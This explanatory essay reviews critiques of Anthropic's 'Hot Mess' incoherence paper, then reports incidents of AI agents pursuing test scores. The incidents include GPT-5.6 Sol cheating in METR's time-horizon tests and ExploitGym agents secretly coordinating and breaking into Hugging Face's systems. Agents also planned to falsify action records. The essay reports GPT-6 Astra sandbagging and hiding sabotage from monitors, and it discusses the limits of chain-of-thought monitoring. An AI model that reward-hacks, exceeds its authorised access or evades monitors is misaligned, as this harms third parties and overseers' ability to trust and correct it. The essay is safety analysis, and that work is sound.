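RobertM, a LessWrong writer, objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the measure is only a ratio. A model that is almost never wrong can score close to 1 if its few errors are scattered. In the table above, replacing the machine that makes 84 and 96 with the one that makes 98 and 104 reduces both bias and variance, yet error-incoherence rises from 0.26 to 0.9.

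He also pointed out that bias can come from lack of ability. A small network that can't follow the surface to its lowest point isn't pursuing a different one. Similarly, a model that has learned a false fact will give the same wrong answer to a quiz question every time without having a wrong goal. This objection seems right, and it means that a fall in bias is not evidence of a fall in misdirected goals. RobertM also argued that most of the results on model size show coherence staying the same or improving as models grow. Gemma 3, another family of models, became more coherent with size on four of five groups of questions.

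The researchers accepted, in replies under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications, especially for superintelligence. They revised their blog post, and a later version of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the measure "error-incoherence", where the conference abstract has "incoherence". They still defended the main argument, replying that even in a model that is rarely wrong, scattered errors are better than consistent ones, because when errors are scattered, any unintended goal would change from one run to the next.

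They also denied having ignored deceptive systems, arguing that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want, which would show up as bias. That holds for a schemer that acts on its aim during the measurement. But a deceptively aligned model would try to answer the science questions correctly and pass the programming tests, so nobody could tell from its few errors what it was waiting to do.

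*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about long reasoning. Because harder questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and found more scatter in the longer ones, with similar accuracy. The critique suggests that the questions themselves could cause this, since a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long one can support any of them. If so, the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes a model less coherent, though the result might still predict scattered errors on long tasks that also leave room for many plausible mistakes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the paper's single measure of incoherence mixes failures that have different causes and would need different remedies.

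Graham and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and report that most conventional measures of consistency improve with model size, the opposite of the trend in that paper. Both findings can be true, because larger models may give steadier answers overall while scatter accounts for a larger share of their remaining errors, as with the two paperclip machines. But people with the older worry about capable optimisers would expect larger models to be steadier, so the data give little reason to be confident that growing ability will protect anyone from an AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal.

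Hägele and colleagues also split bias into two parts, which correspond closely to failures of inner and outer alignment. They believe outer misalignment was negligible in their tasks, where everybody wanted a correct answer or a passed test. They expect inner misalignment and variance to shrink as models improve, so a badly specified training objective would then become the main source of error.

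## Incidents in which AI agents pursued the score

A flaw in a scoring rule matters more when a capable system has days to look for it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models cheated so often in one test that the testers could hardly measure the models' ability. During a different test, hundreds of agents broke into another company's servers.

### One model, three time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their ability by a time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

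In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it treated those attempts.

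| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

The estimates can differ so much because testers can count cheating in different ways. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the testers exclude those four attempts.

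The highest estimate measures how well Sol gets a passing score, and the lowest measures how well it does the task as set. Neither quite measures its ability, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Excluding the cheating doesn't solve this, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it did not think Sol was significantly ahead of other leading models at software work.

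The spread shows that scores in these tests did not reliably reflect task success. It doesn't show whether Sol was pursuing task success or the score, because a model that tries the task first and cheats when it gets stuck could produce the same figures as one that cares only about the score. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

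In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use one specified software flaw to obtain a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. The instructions said that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there came from the unsolved 198. About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to parts of its internal systems.

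Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

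They also found that the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents could produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool that check. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and submitting the flag would have been enough.

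Commenters under the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, discussed whether the agents had invented this check. One pointed out that ExploitGym's public code does penalise flags obtained the wrong way, so the agents had made a reasonable but false inference.

The mistake matters to anyone trying to predict such a system's behaviour from its scoring function. An agent that pursues the score acts on its own model of the scorer, much as the workshop's machine acts on its model of the wire feed. An engineer who knew only OpenAI's scoring code would therefore have wrongly expected such an agent to submit the flag and stop.

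### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI calls the incident reward hacking and writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

One reason for their judgement is that the agents could already produce any flag and were often confident that the intended solution didn't exist, so they had little use for an answer key. Their judgement also rests on the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Other AI agents read this reasoning and recorded every motive they found.

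| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI analysts classified about 60 of the 100 agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications carefully. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The 100 agents joined after others had found a way in, so their reasons may differ from those of the agents that started the attack.

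The judgement seems right in its emphasis, mainly because it fits what the agents already had. But 89 of the 100 also showed interest in solutions or records, so the two accounts overlap a lot. On either account, the agents were looking for something that would help them pass, though many had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

The interest in infrastructure and login details resembles what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, since these would be useful for almost any task. The ordinary aim of passing a test was enough to produce it.

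### A goal, a habit or a misunderstanding

This behaviour has at least three possible explanations. The agents may have learned a general goal of scoring well, repeated habits that training had rewarded, or misread the task and thought the attack was allowed.

The evidence least supports the last explanation, Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating. Wijk and colleagues searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended. They found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Most of those that expressed doubts carried on. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), earlier models also knew that cheating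 went against users' intentions and did it anyway.

There is direct evidence for habits, because OpenAI searched its training records and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and was also rewarded. Cheating and attempts to break into surrounding systems became more common during training runs that contributed to the incident.

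These rewards could also have strengthened a general goal of scoring well, so the training records don't show whether the agents had a goal or a set of habits. The agents' persistence and flexibility are evidence for a goal. They planned for days around their beliefs about one scorer, which a narrow habit such as skipping difficult tests would not explain.

The agents' willingness to help one another counts against the simplest version of that goal, in which each agent cares only about its own score. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some risked failing so that others could learn about the scorer. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early for this purpose, though it had reasoned that its chance of passing might already be close to zero. A habit of cooperation explains these sacrifices better than a desire for points. OpenAI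 trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes this training led them to collaborate through unofficial channels too.

Experimenters could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | If the limits of the task become clearer | If the agent comes to believe that graders reward admitting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of scoring well | Stops only if it expects crossing them to cost points | Admits failure |
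| Trained habits | May continue where the situation resembles training | Changes little |
| Misreading | Stops | Changes little while it still thinks the attack is allowed |

OpenAI has results relevant to the first change. When it gave models the software and instructions used in ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. The agents in July already knew they were out of bounds, so the new instructions probably did more than correct a misreading. They may have triggered different habits, or led the models to expect a different kind of grading.

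Changing beliefs about graders is harder, because models can be suspicious of what a prompt tells them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Their measure, the grader gap, is

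gap = (share of list comprehensions when graders reward them) − (share when graders reward ordinary loops)

If the first copy uses list comprehensions 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 40 points, which means the model tends to follow the grader rather than the developer. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap, and one with a fixed style would have a gap of 0.

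Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow during training. In another experiment, a model had to promise not to use a tool it needed for its task. Whether the version from late in training kept its promise depended strongly on whether it believed graders reward honesty or finishing the task.

Changing only the model's belief while keeping the task the same gives much better evidence of a goal than observing a hack does. It doesn't show whether the model pursues a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else. The o3 results also can't establish why a different model acted as it did in July. Wijk and colleagues could not question the internal research model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers had no access to it either.

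A simpler experiment would repeat the July test with agents that have good reason to believe the flag alone determines the score. Agents that wanted to pass would submit the flag and stop. If the agents kept exploring other companies' systems, habit would be the better explanation.

OpenAI later built a test from the incident, with difficult or impossible tasks. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. Behaviour on such tasks therefore improved, but a model that pursued the score would also have stayed within its authorised target if it expected graders to penalise going beyond it.

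### Written reasoning as evidence

Most of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from their chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it acts. Two agents might download the same dataset, one to find a solution and the other to find out how the scorer works, and only their reasoning would show the difference. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. Before answering 4, the model writes that it should give an even number, so the answer is unlikely to be a simple mistake.

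The agents' reasoning in July is more credible because they don't seem to have written it for an audience. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions to fool the scorer, but didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged. Their admissions that an action was out of scope are also hard to explain as attempts to look good.

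A model's written reasoning is still an incomplete record of what determines its actions. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them, and that what it writes often doesn't match what it does. Reasoning can also be too long to interpret. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that wrote so much about what its developers would want it to think they wanted that its reasoning could be read in nearly any way.

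A model can think about a score without pursuing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It uses "oversight gaming" only when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. If a model notes that a grader will run its program, and then writes a correct program, it is metagaming but not oversight gaming.

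This kind of evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes hid sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. The company stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

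If a model reveals less, its silence is less reassuring. Suppose a model that pursues the score mentions the grader in 80 per cent of its runs, and one that pursues the task does so in 10 per cent. A run with no mention is then 4.5 times as likely from the second model as from the first (90 per cent against 20). If the first model learns to mention the grader in only 20 per cent of its runs, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and a run with no mention is almost no evidence of which goal the model pursues. An explicit plan to fool the grader would still be strong evidence that it pursues the score.

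METR had anticipated this problem in June. It found Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. One reason was that OpenAI had avoided training against the chain of thought, which could teach a model to conceal its intentions. METR warned that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to evade detection. Astra's better record could mean either that it has come to respect its limits or that it has learned what its graders look for. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its reasoning.
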